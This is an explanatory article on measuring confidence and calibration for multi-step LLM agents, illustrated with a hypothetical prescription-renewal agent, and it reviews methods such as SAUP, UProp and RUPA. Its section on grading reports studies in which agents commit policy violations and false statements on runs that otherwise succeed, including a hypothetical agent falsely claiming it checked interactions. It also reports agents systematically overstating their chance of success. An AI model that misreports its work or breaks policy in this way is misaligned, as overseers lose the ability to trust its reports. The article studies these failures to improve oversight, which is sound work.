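# From confidence in a single AI output to confidence in an agent's multi-step decisions

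## What changes when the thing to be trusted is a whole decision

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its actions and using tools such as databases, search engines and messaging systems. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, which writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Somebody may still catch a wrong sentence from a chatbot, but an agent's mistake can be a booking, a payment or a changed medical record. Anyone who hands such work to an agent needs a way to tell, case by case, whether it can go ahead or a person should check it first.

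The standard aid in deciding whether to trust an AI output is a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the output is right. Researchers developed these scores for single answers to single questions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) sorted a core of 120 papers on the subject by date and found hardly any work on agents before 2024. Most methods people now use to judge agents therefore come from question answering.

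### Three sources of a confidence score

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact, and the chatbot answers that they do not. How sure should the pharmacist be?

A confidence score can be computed from the probability the model gave each token as it wrote. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.87. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses the geometric mean among other variants. Lin and colleagues trace the use of such scores for language models to papers from 2021. The score requires no extra model calls, but it measures how likely the wording was, and a true statement can score low because its probability is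 split among many possible wordings. It also requires access to the token probabilities, which *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading models do not consistently provide.

Another source is agreement, measured by asking the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its writing, and counting how often the answers match. This approach took shape around 2023. Semantic entropy, a refinement from the same year, first groups the answers by meaning, so that "no" and "they don't interact" count as the same answer. The method needs ten answers for every one the pharmacist wanted, and it still gives a perfect score to a model that makes the same mistake every time.

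The pharmacist can also ask the chatbot how sure it is. Work on such stated confidence dates from 2022. This method takes little computation and works with any model, but models tend to give high, round numbers, and their answers vary with the phrasing of the request. A variant, also from 2022, shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it assigns to the word "True", which combines stated confidence with token probabilities. Early results were encouraging, with sufficiently large models roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Lin and colleagues add that later training on human preferences can make stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident.

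### How to grade a score

"Calibrated" and the terms that compete with it have exact meanings. The table shows the chatbot's invented answers to ten questions about drug pairs, five given with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6. The last column shows a forecaster who only looks up the chatbot's overall success rate, six in ten, and states 0.6 every time.

| Question | Chatbot's confidence | Answer correct? | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 0.6 |
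|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.75 | 6 of 10 | 0.225 | 0.24 |

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Formally, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every p that occurs, where Y = 1 for a correct answer and c is the confidence. The chatbot is overconfident in both groups, since its 0.9 answers are right 80% of the time and its 0.6 answers 40% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages those gaps, weighted by group size, which gives ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15. The result depends on how the analyst groups the answers, and Lin and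 colleagues note that this choice can change which method looks best.

Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 10/2)/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

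The lazy forecaster, which always gives a confidence of 0.6, is perfectly calibrated because 60% of the answers are right. Its ECE is zero, which is better than the chatbot's, but its AUROC is 0.5, and it doesn't help the pharmacist find the four wrong answers. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is lower, and therefore better, for the chatbot (0.225) than for the lazy forecaster (0.24). A decomposition from 1973 breaks the score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For the chatbot, that is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24. The lazy forecaster's penalty and reward are both zero, so its score is just the base-rate term, 0.24.

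Good calibration can be misleading for agents in practice, because some of them succeed very often on some tasks. In an experiment by Oh and colleagues on τ²-bench, which tests how agents serve simulated customers, Kimi-K2.5 succeeded in 96.5% of the telecom tasks. A confidence score of 96.5% on every run would have been perfectly calibrated but would have flagged none of the failures.

The pharmacist usually uses a score for selective prediction, accepting the answers above a threshold and passing the others to someone else. With a threshold of 0.8, the chatbot keeps five of the ten questions and gets one of them wrong, so its error rate falls from 40% to 20%, and the pharmacist looks up the other five. Moving the threshold trades coverage against risk. The constant forecaster doesn't allow this tradeoff, because any threshold accepts all of its answers or none of them.

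### An agent that renews prescriptions

In a hypothetical hospital, a patient with diabetes asks an AI agent for another 90 days of metformin, a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The agent reads the patient's record, checks for drug interactions, computes a dose, writes the order and messages the pharmacy. Each action, together with what it returns, is a step. The full sequence from request to end is a run, which research papers call a trajectory. The decision is what the run commits to in the world, judged on both the result and how the agent reached it.

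Real systems come close to this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to process 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorize every request. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a newer Utah pilot, by August AI, that compares each refill request with pharmacy data and screens for drug interactions.

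### What the extra steps bring

Suppose the last kidney test in the metformin patient's record is eighteen months old, and the patient's kidneys have worsened since. The agent reads the old value accurately, finds no drug interactions, and chooses a dose that is correct for that value. The order matches the dose, and the message matches the order. Someone who graded the five steps one at a time might pass them all, and the patient would still get too much of the drug.

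Errors carry forward like this because every step takes the earlier ones as given. Lin and colleagues point out that a tool given a plausible but wrong input can still return a result that looks valid, which later steps then treat as correct. They also cite a finding that a language model may write later sentences that support an early false claim, even when it can identify the same claim as false in isolation. So four clean steps after the first are weak evidence that the first was sound, and multiplying the confidence of each step may not give the right confidence for the whole run.

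The stale test is also an example of a fault outside the model, because a model can correctly assign a high probability to its own words while the database behind them is wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares two sources a renewal system might read. A pharmacy fill record lists the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. A full health record may add kidney and liver values, allergies, new diagnoses and discharge notes, and those notes may show that a hospital stopped a drug that the fill data still list as active. Doctronic's drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which removes many of the renewals where a full record would matter most, but the hypothetical agent has no such limit.

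Oh and colleagues tested whether the agent's model could also estimate how uncertain incoming information is, using messages from users. On τ²-bench, a second language model plays the customer, so they could compare the probabilities the agent's model gave to the customer's messages with those from the model that wrote them. The two sets of probabilities differed markedly. The researchers suggest an auxiliary model of the environment as a possible remedy and report some promising early results.

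Extra steps also help, because they let an agent gather information that should reduce its uncertainty. A chatbot that lacks a fact can only guess or decline, but the renewal agent can request a new kidney test, ask the patient about other medicines or consult a second database. The right step depends on the kind of uncertainty, which a single score of 0.7 does not identify. The agent should ask a question if the request is ambiguous, search if a fact is missing, and check a second source if a tool is unreliable.

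Some of an agent's steps are hard to undo. Reading the wrong page of a record wastes only a moment, but an order that has reached a pharmacy may still be filled after the clinic notices the error and withdraws it. *CancelRx Case Study* cites a 2003 study in which pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the medications that clinics had meant to stop. Clinics can now send electronic cancellation messages by the same route as electronic prescriptions. These messages usually work, though they can't undo doses the patient has already taken. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* cites a pilot study by Pitts and colleagues, in which the messages stopped the drug in the pharmacy's software 92.4% of the time, and work by Chui and colleagues with a figure of 93%.

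Whether two drugs interact has one correct answer, but an agent can renew a prescription correctly in many ways. It can check interactions before or after it computes the dose, and get a fresh kidney value from the laboratory or from another clinic. If the model gives its chosen action a low probability, it may lack the knowledge to choose, or several actions may be equally good. Oh and colleagues list telling these cases apart as an open problem, because the probability alone does not show which applies.

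Agreement scores have the same difficulty in a worse form. Sentences are fairly easy to group by meaning, but actions are harder to group because two different database queries can return the same result, as Lin and colleagues observe, and the same request sent twice can return different results if something has changed in between. Repeating whole runs also costs much more than repeating single outputs, and a hospital would have to make sure that the repeats did not place real orders. Bouchard and Chauhan tested the older scores from all three sources on agents and found them often useful, but unevenly so.

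Timing may be the plainest difference. A finished answer can be scored before anyone acts on it, but by the time a run is finished, the pharmacy already has the message. A hospital that wants to stop a harmful order needs a score while the run is still going, and it could use either step confidence or decision confidence. Step confidence is the estimated probability that one step is right. Decision confidence is the estimated probability that the whole run will succeed, given what has happened so far: Pr(Y = 1 | hₜ), where Y = 1 now means a successful run and hₜ is the history up to step t. In the metformin case, the step confidence for the dose arithmetic could reasonably be 0.99, while the decision confidence should be far lower. Calibration carries over directly, so of the runs given a decision confidence of 80% after the third step, 80% should succeed.

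### Choosing what to grade

All these measures compare a score with an outcome, so somebody has to decide what counts as success, and for what unit.

Grading each step shows where a run went wrong and supports early warnings, but it is laborious. Of 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, only 4 grade every turn. Lin and colleagues distinguish two conventions for judging a step "right". Under the first, a step succeeds if it meets its own local goal, so every step of the metformin run passes. Under the second, a step succeeds if the run can still end well afterwards. The dose calculation still passes, because the agent could order a new test and correct itself, but the message to the pharmacy fails if the order can't be corrected afterwards. The first kind of label is easier to observe but is a poor guide to how the whole run will turn out. The second depends by definition on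 whether the run can still end well, but nobody can observe that directly during the run.

Grading the run as a whole avoids the problem. The examiner checks once, at the end, whether the right order exists, which is how most benchmarks work. But this check can miss other mistakes. The agent may have renewed the drug correctly but left the old prescription active, so the patient can collect both, or it may have copied the entire medical record into the message to the pharmacy. A third option is therefore to grade the run plus its side effects, meaning anything else the agent changed or disclosed.

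Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, offer a workable way to look for these. They divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, because each can go wrong differently. Reading raises questions of privacy and authorization. Writing, meaning any change to a database, raises questions of permission and reversibility. Communicating raises the question of whether the agent's statements match the data it saw, the rules it works under and what it did. An agent that tells the patient it has checked for interactions when it hasn't has misreported its own actions, which is a communication failure even if the prescription is correct.

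Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state but commits violations along the way. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which agents handle orders and bookings under a written policy. A language model then checked each run for policy violations, false statements, ignored wishes and unanswered questions. Between 27% and 78% of the officially successful runs contained at least one of these. The researchers read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages are dated, but grading only the end state would miss such violations by any model. The grading method can also change which agent looks better. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68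 to 0.61 on outcomes alone, but lost by 0.16 to 0.27 once violations disqualified a run.

A violation matters even if the patient got the right drug, partly because the good result may have been luck. An agent that skips the interaction check will do no harm to a patient who takes nothing else, but it may seriously harm the next one. The habit of skipping the check is evidence about the risk to all patients, not only the one whose outcome is known. Some rules also protect interests that the outcome does not reflect, such as the privacy of the record or a physician's right to authorize the order.

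One could reasonably object that some rules matter more than others. The test by Cao and colleagues disqualifies a run for any violation, so misstating a refund rule counts as much as taking a forbidden action. They name graded penalties as a natural next step. A hospital would have to decide which violations void a renewal and which are only recorded to be fixed later. Written rules also leave out much of what a good pharmacist does without being told.

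The definition of success affects measured calibration. GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of the retail tasks when judged by outcome alone, and on 58% when violations also counted as failures. A forecaster who always predicted 79% would be perfectly calibrated under the first definition and overconfident by 21 percentage points under the second.

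## Mathematical analysis: what confidence in each step says about the whole

Suppose the renewal agent gets each step right 95% of the time. The obvious way to estimate its chance of getting a whole run right is to multiply the probabilities for each step, which gives 0.95⁵, or 77%, for five steps and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for twenty. Under this product rule, an agent that is usually right at each step will probably fail on a long enough job.

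The rule depends on two assumptions that agents often violate. The first is that the steps are independent, so success at one step doesn't change the odds of success at the next. The second is that every mistake is final, so a run succeeds only if all its steps do.

### Two calibrated steps and a wrong product

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why independence matters. In their example, an agent takes two steps that depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the agent succeeds in half of its runs.

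If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, a confidence of 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated for each step and the product is still 0.25, but the agent never succeeds. The step confidences are identical in the two cases, so no formula using only those numbers can give the correct probability of success in both.

The missing quantity is the correlation between the steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes (zero if they are independent), then

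Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The product rule gives 0.81.

That error is small, and it can't get very large for two reliable steps. Each step fails in only 10% of runs, so both succeed in between 80% and 90% of runs. But the possible error grows quickly with the number of steps. If twenty steps each succeed 95% of the time, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero, if each run fails at exactly one step, to 95%, if all the failures occur in the same runs.

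### Success given success so far

There is an exact product, but it multiplies different numbers. Let qₜ be the probability that step t succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. Under the assumption that mistakes are final, the reliability R of an n-step run is

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the steps depend on each other. The complement, λₜ = 1 − qₜ, is called the hazard, a term from survival analysis for the chance that a patient dies or a machine fails in the next period, given survival so far.

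To see how qₜ can differ from a step's ordinary success rate pₜ, suppose half the hospital's patients have complete records, and the agent gets every step right for them. The other half have messy records, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, independently. Averaged over all patients, each step succeeds 95% of the time.

| Steps in the run | Product rule | True success rate | Success at the last step, given a clean run so far |
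|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 96.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 98.8% |

Later steps succeed more often because runs on messy cases tend to fail earlier, not because the agent improves. A run with nineteen correct steps behind it probably belongs to a patient with a complete record. The product rule doesn't account for this because it applies the same 95% to every step.

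A hospital would want to know more than the overall 56%. A monitor with access to the state of the record would assign a decision confidence of 100% to the complete cases and 0.9²⁰, or 12%, to the messy ones. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the hazard from the history of the particular run rather than using an average for each step.

Estimating the hazard at each step takes a lot of data, because only runs without an earlier error can be used to measure how often that step fails. With 1,000 recorded runs and a constant hazard of 5%, only about 377 would reach the twentieth step without an error. The standard error of the estimated hazard would rise from 0.7 percentage points at the first step to 1.1 at the twentieth. Splitting the runs further, by drug or by type of record, leaves fewer in each group. This is one reason Lin and colleagues report calibration with group sizes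 at separate checkpoints along a run.

### How far off can the product be?

Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the product rule's error. The idea is to turn the wrong product into the right one by swapping one factor at a time. For three steps, where q₁ = p₁ because nothing comes before the first step,

q₁q₂q₃ − p₁p₂p₃ = p₁(q₂ − p₂)p₃ + p₁q₂(q₃ − p₃).

The factors around each bracket are probabilities, so they cannot increase its absolute value. The total error is therefore at most |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃|. The same argument works for any number of steps, with one such term for each step after the first.

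Each gap depends on a correlation. Let Rₖ₋₁ be the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and let ρₖ be the correlation between success at step k and a clean run up to that point. The covariance of those two events is Rₖ₋₁(qₖ − pₖ). By the definition of correlation, it is also ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √(Rₖ₋₁(1 − Rₖ₋₁)). Setting the two equal and dividing by Rₖ₋₁ gives

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

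In the earlier example of two 90% steps, this is 0.5 × 0.3 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.05. So the second step succeeds 95% of the time after a successful first step, and the probability that both succeed is again 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The last factor in the formula grows as clean runs become rarer, so the same correlation matters more late in a run. In the example of complete and messy records, the gaps over twenty steps add up to 0.43, while the product rule is off by 0.20, so the limit holds but is loose. Lin and colleagues calculate that in a representative 20-step setting, the limit passes 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13. Beyond that point it is useless, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

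Few people have measured how strong the correlations are in real agents. Lin and colleagues measured them in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where an agent had up to 50 steps and the researchers had an exact label for each one. In both models they tested, a step's success correlated positively with the success of all the steps before it, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. The product of the step success rates underestimated the chance that every step succeeded at every length beyond the first few steps, as the formula predicts for positive correlation.

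They found much less dependence in a simpler experiment, where a model answered chains of questions. The correlation was positive in only one of four conditions, where chains of reasoning shared a context. That correlation was small, its interval barely excluded zero, and the researchers did not correct for testing four conditions. They suggest that the dependence is stronger in ALFWorld because later steps directly use the actions and observations from earlier steps. That is plausible, and the renewal agent works the same way, but results from two models in one simulated environment can't show how large the effect would be in a hospital.

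When steps are positively correlated, the product rule underestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds, provided it uses the true success rates. In practice people multiply the confidences that the agent reports, and those may be too high. In the example of complete and messy records, an agent that reported 0.97 for every step would get a product of 0.97²⁰, or 54%. This is very close to the true 56%, but only because the agent's overconfidence happened to offset the effect of correlation. In the question chains, overconfidence was the larger error, so the product was too high. Since positive correlation makes the product too low, the step confidences need checking when the product is far above the observed success rate.

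### Agents that fix their mistakes

The analysis so far has treated any failed step as a failure of the whole run. But many agents retry a failed tool call, rephrase a search or make a new plan, so the run can still succeed.

A single retry per step can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time, independently, and the agent notices every failure and tries once more. Each step then fails only if both attempts fail, so it succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all twenty steps of a task succeed 95% of the time, compared with 36% without retries. If the agent notices only half of its failures, all twenty succeed 59% of the time. The retry doesn't help at all if the second attempt always fails for the same reason as the first.

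So the benefit depends on which errors the agent can detect. If a database times out, the agent gets an error message and can try again. The stale kidney test in the metformin case returns an ordinary number, so the agent has no reason to retry.

Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le that allows for recovery. It treats the agent as moving between a few states, two of which, success and failure, are permanent. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing successfully at the next step, a 5% chance of getting into trouble, and an 85% chance of staying on track. An agent in trouble has a 50% chance of getting back on track, a 30% chance of failing for good, and a 20% chance of staying in trouble. If a is the eventual success rate from "on track" and b the rate from "in trouble", then

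a = 0.10 + 0.85a + 0.05b and b = 0.50a + 0.20b.

The solution is a = 84% and b = 53%. Here b is the decision confidence for an agent that has already made a mistake; the product rule would make it zero. The calculation assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, so whoever defines the states has to capture everything that affects that move. An agent that hasn't noticed the stale test would look on track.

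Another option is to keep the product but label steps by the second grading convention described earlier, under which a step succeeds if the run can still end well afterwards. This resolves the coin puzzle, because in its second version every run is bound to fail from the first step, so a confidence of 0.5 at that step is no longer calibrated. The product becomes exact by construction, but estimating whether a run can still end well is the original problem again.

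### Uncertainty in the request, the actions and the replies

The product rule also leaves out where the uncertainty comes from. Oh and colleagues give a more general formulation that covers the whole run. A run begins with a task and a user's request. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the history and receives an observation, such as a database result or a reply from the user. The environment consists of the interaction log, which the agent can see in full, and the database, which it can see only through its tools.

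They then write the total uncertainty U of a run as a sum:

U(run) = U(task and request) + Σ [U(actionₜ | history) + U(observationₜ | actionₜ, environment)].

A common choice for U is entropy, the average of −log p over the possible outcomes. Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. The sum works because the probability of a whole sequence is a product of conditional probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums.

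In the renewal case, the first term is large if the patient writes only "same as last time, please" and takes four drugs. An action term is large if the agent could equally well query the hospital's laboratory or an outside clinic. An observation term is large if the agent can't predict how the patient will answer when it asks about other medicines.

Older measures are special cases that leave out some terms. Measures of confidence in a chatbot's answer usually keep only one action term, the uncertainty of the answer given the question. Methods for chains of reasoning keep all the action terms and add them, average them or take the largest. Most of them leave out both the ambiguity of the request and everything that tools and users send back.

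This formulation makes information gathering easier to analyze. Ordering a new kidney test adds two terms to the sum, one for the action and one for the observation. But the result may make the choice of dose much more certain, which shrinks a later term. Oh and colleagues argue that a good measure must capture both how uncertainty spreads from step to step and how new information reduces it, and that most existing methods capture only the spread.

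They require only that successful runs have lower total uncertainty, on average, than failed ones. Many individual runs can still rank in the wrong order, and a low total doesn't correspond to a particular chance of success.

The paper tested simpler scores than the full sum. These averaged uncertainty over the agent's actions in τ²-bench runs by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, using token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, with several results close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so an agent's growing certainty did not indicate success. The full sum, which includes observation terms, remains mostly a framework because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the uncertainty of incoming information.

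### Weighting the steps: SAUP

Other researchers have built scores that carry uncertainty from one step to the next. An early one is SAUP ("situation awareness uncertainty propagation"). Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *SAUP*, arguing that the same uncertainty can matter more at one point in a run than at another. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, later changed how SAUP scores a single step.

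SAUP first computes the entropy of the agent's written reasoning and of its action at each step, adjusts both for length and adds them. It then measures two distances with a small language model. "Inquiry drift" is how far the run has moved from the original question, and the "inference gap" is how poorly the agent's thought or action fits what it observed at that step. A hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool for inferring unseen states from a sequence of measurements, uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on a correct path, has deviated moderately or has deviated a lot. The result is a weight Wᵢ for each step's uncertainty Uᵢ, and the score for an n-step run is

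U(run) = √((1/n) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²).

If three steps each have an uncertainty of 0.2, the score is 0.38 with weights of 1, 1 and 3, compared with 0.2 if all the weights are 1. Squaring makes one bad step count for more than it would in a plain average.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on agents built on two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o, which answered questions using Wikipedia or a search engine. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts; StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions with hidden intermediate steps; and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The largest gains were on StrategyQA, where SAUP had an AUROC of 0.78 with the larger Llama model, compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy, the best of the older scores.

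The weights did not always help. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, SAUP scored 0.778, slightly below the 0.785 from an unweighted geometric mean over the steps. The hidden Markov model also needs hand-labelled examples, which the researchers acknowledge are expensive and may not carry over to complicated settings.

SAUP would probably fail to flag the stale kidney test. The agent stays on topic, its reasoning fits the number it read, and its confidence in its next action is high. Even a large weight wouldn't help much, because the weight multiplies the step's own uncertainty, which is close to zero.

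### Separating inherited uncertainty: UProp

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how much of the uncertainty at a step comes from the steps before it. Suppose the metformin patient's record contains two recent kidney values from different laboratories, and the agent picks either one with equal probability. Each value leads to a different dose, so before the agent picks, two doses are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Once it has picked, the dose is certain. The dose step therefore inherits the whole bit from the earlier choice and adds no uncertainty of its own.

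In general, the entropy H of decision yₜ, given the request x, splits exactly into two parts:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x).

The first part is the step's uncertainty once the earlier decisions are fixed, which the older scores measure. The second part, the mutual information, is how much knowing the earlier decisions would reduce uncertainty about the current one.

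Computing the inherited part directly would require exploring every branch. With ten candidate decisions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible runs. UProp instead samples ten runs. At each step of a run, it draws ten candidates, picks one at random according to its probability and continues from that one. This takes 500 sampled decisions if each run has five steps. UProp then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the candidates at earlier steps differed. If all ten candidates at a step were nearly the same, that step passes on very little uncertainty.

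The shortcut assumes that a small change in one decision causes only a small change in what the agent is likely to do next. Duan and colleagues measure how much a decision changes by comparing text, which seems risky for actions because orders for 100 mg and 1,000 mg differ by only a comma and a zero.

The tests of UProp covered tasks in a Linux operating system, such as finding a particular file, and question answering with Wikipedia. On the Linux tasks, UProp's AUROC averaged 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best older score averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. One model in each test did slightly better with an older score. Removing the inherited part of UProp lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the model.

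Duan and colleagues note that this much sampling could slow down a real system. A hospital would also need a safe copy of its systems to run the ten repeats in. The derivation assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine the environment's response, so it leaves out uncertainty from an unreliable tool.

### Linking distant steps: RUPA

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats a run as a network, whereas SAUP and UProp treat it as a line of steps. Its method, RUPA, links an earlier event to the current step if the two seem related. It uses seven kinds of link. One connects the current step to the latest message from the user or environment, another to an earlier action that the step repeats, and another to an observation that contained an error. RUPA finds these links with simple rules based on text similarity and cue words such as "therefore", "instead" and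 "timeout".

Each event starts with its own uncertainty. For the agent's steps this is entropy, and for tool results it reflects visible problems such as failures, empty responses and contradictions. RUPA then averages the uncertainty of the linked events, giving more weight to some kinds of link and less to older events. It adds a measure of how far the step has strayed from the original goal.

A step that looks safe by itself can look risky once RUPA accounts for a failed query it depends on. Suppose the step has an uncertainty of 0.1 and is linked to the previous step, which also has 0.1, and to a failed database query three events back, which has 0.9. With the default settings, equal reliability for both kinds of link and no drift from the goal, the query gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.8² = 0.54 and the previous step gets 0.35. The weighted average of their uncertainties is 0.59. RUPA combines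 this with a running average of past uncertainty, say 0.3, in proportions of 70 to 30, which gives 0.50. Adding the step's own 0.1 brings its score to 0.60.

Ma and colleagues used six open models to compare RUPA with five other scores on τ²-bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and GAIA, a set of open-ended problems for AI assistants. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, from 0.577 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.861 for Gemma 4 31B. It was only 0.01 to 0.05 above the next-best score, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of score. RUPA was not the best in every individual comparison. On τ²-bench with GPT-OSS-120B, for example, UProp had an AUROC of 0.716 and RUPA 0.577.

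For MiniMax-M2.7, the full method averaged 0.718. Replacing the network's links with random ones lowered this to 0.681, about the same as having no network. This is fairly good evidence that the links carry information and that the improvement doesn't come just from extra calculation, although keeping only a random half of the links worked nearly as well, averaging 0.705.

The study also provides a partial check on the earlier methods. For MiniMax-M2.7, SAUP and UProp both averaged 0.67, slightly below the 0.685 from plain token probabilities. Ma and colleagues rebuilt both methods from their descriptions because no official code was available, so the originals might have done better. Still, a method that outperforms others in its own paper may not do so with other agents and tasks.

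Run length is another reason for caution, because long runs fail more often and many of these scores depend on the number of steps. Lin and colleagues warn that a score can therefore look informative when it mostly reflects run length, and they recommend comparing it with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. The main comparisons for SAUP, UProp and RUPA don't include this baseline.

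### What entropy can't tell about success

Entropy measures how spread out an agent's possible actions are. An agent that chooses at random between two equally good laboratories has one bit of entropy and may succeed every time, while an agent that always prescribes the same wrong dose has zero entropy and always fails. Better estimates of entropy won't fix this, because entropy doesn't depend on which actions are correct.

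In the metformin case, the old test value and the dose computed from it would be the same every time, so even Oh and colleagues' full sum could be close to zero. UProp would measure almost no inherited uncertainty, because its candidates would all match.

Entropy is still useful when an agent's mistakes tend to come with hesitation, and the results above suggest that they often do. Confident failures are harder to detect. Ma and colleagues studied them by grouping MiniMax-M2.7's GAIA runs with similar entropy. Among the runs with the lowest entropy, conventional scores had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, while RUPA reached about 0.85. RUPA can use repeated actions and failed tool calls, which are evidence of how the run is going and not only of the model's confidence. The stale test leaves no such signs, so checking its date would help this patient more than any of these scores.

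None of the three methods produces a probability of success. A RUPA score of 0.60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, and scores can exceed 1. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank runs, so these tests don't measure calibration. To turn a score into a decision confidence, a hospital would need to take past runs with known outcomes and count how often those with similar scores succeeded.

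## Experiments on the confidence agents report or reveal without extra training

The easiest way to get a probability of success is to ask a model to read a task, or the record of a run, and state how likely the run is to succeed. This requires no labelled examples or access to token probabilities, so a hospital could try it on the renewal agent straight away. Several groups have measured how good these answers are and how they compare with token probabilities and with agreement between repeated runs.

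### Asking before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected confidence estimates for 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each task requires an agent to change an existing software project, and tests check whether the change works. The changes are fairly large, averaging 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100 tasks.

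For every attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before and after the work. It could read and search the project but not run code. Before the work, it saw only the task and the project. Afterwards, it also saw the finished code change, or patch. In a variant of the later prompt, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
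|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the averages were far too high, and the errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the predictions for successful tasks were below 30%.

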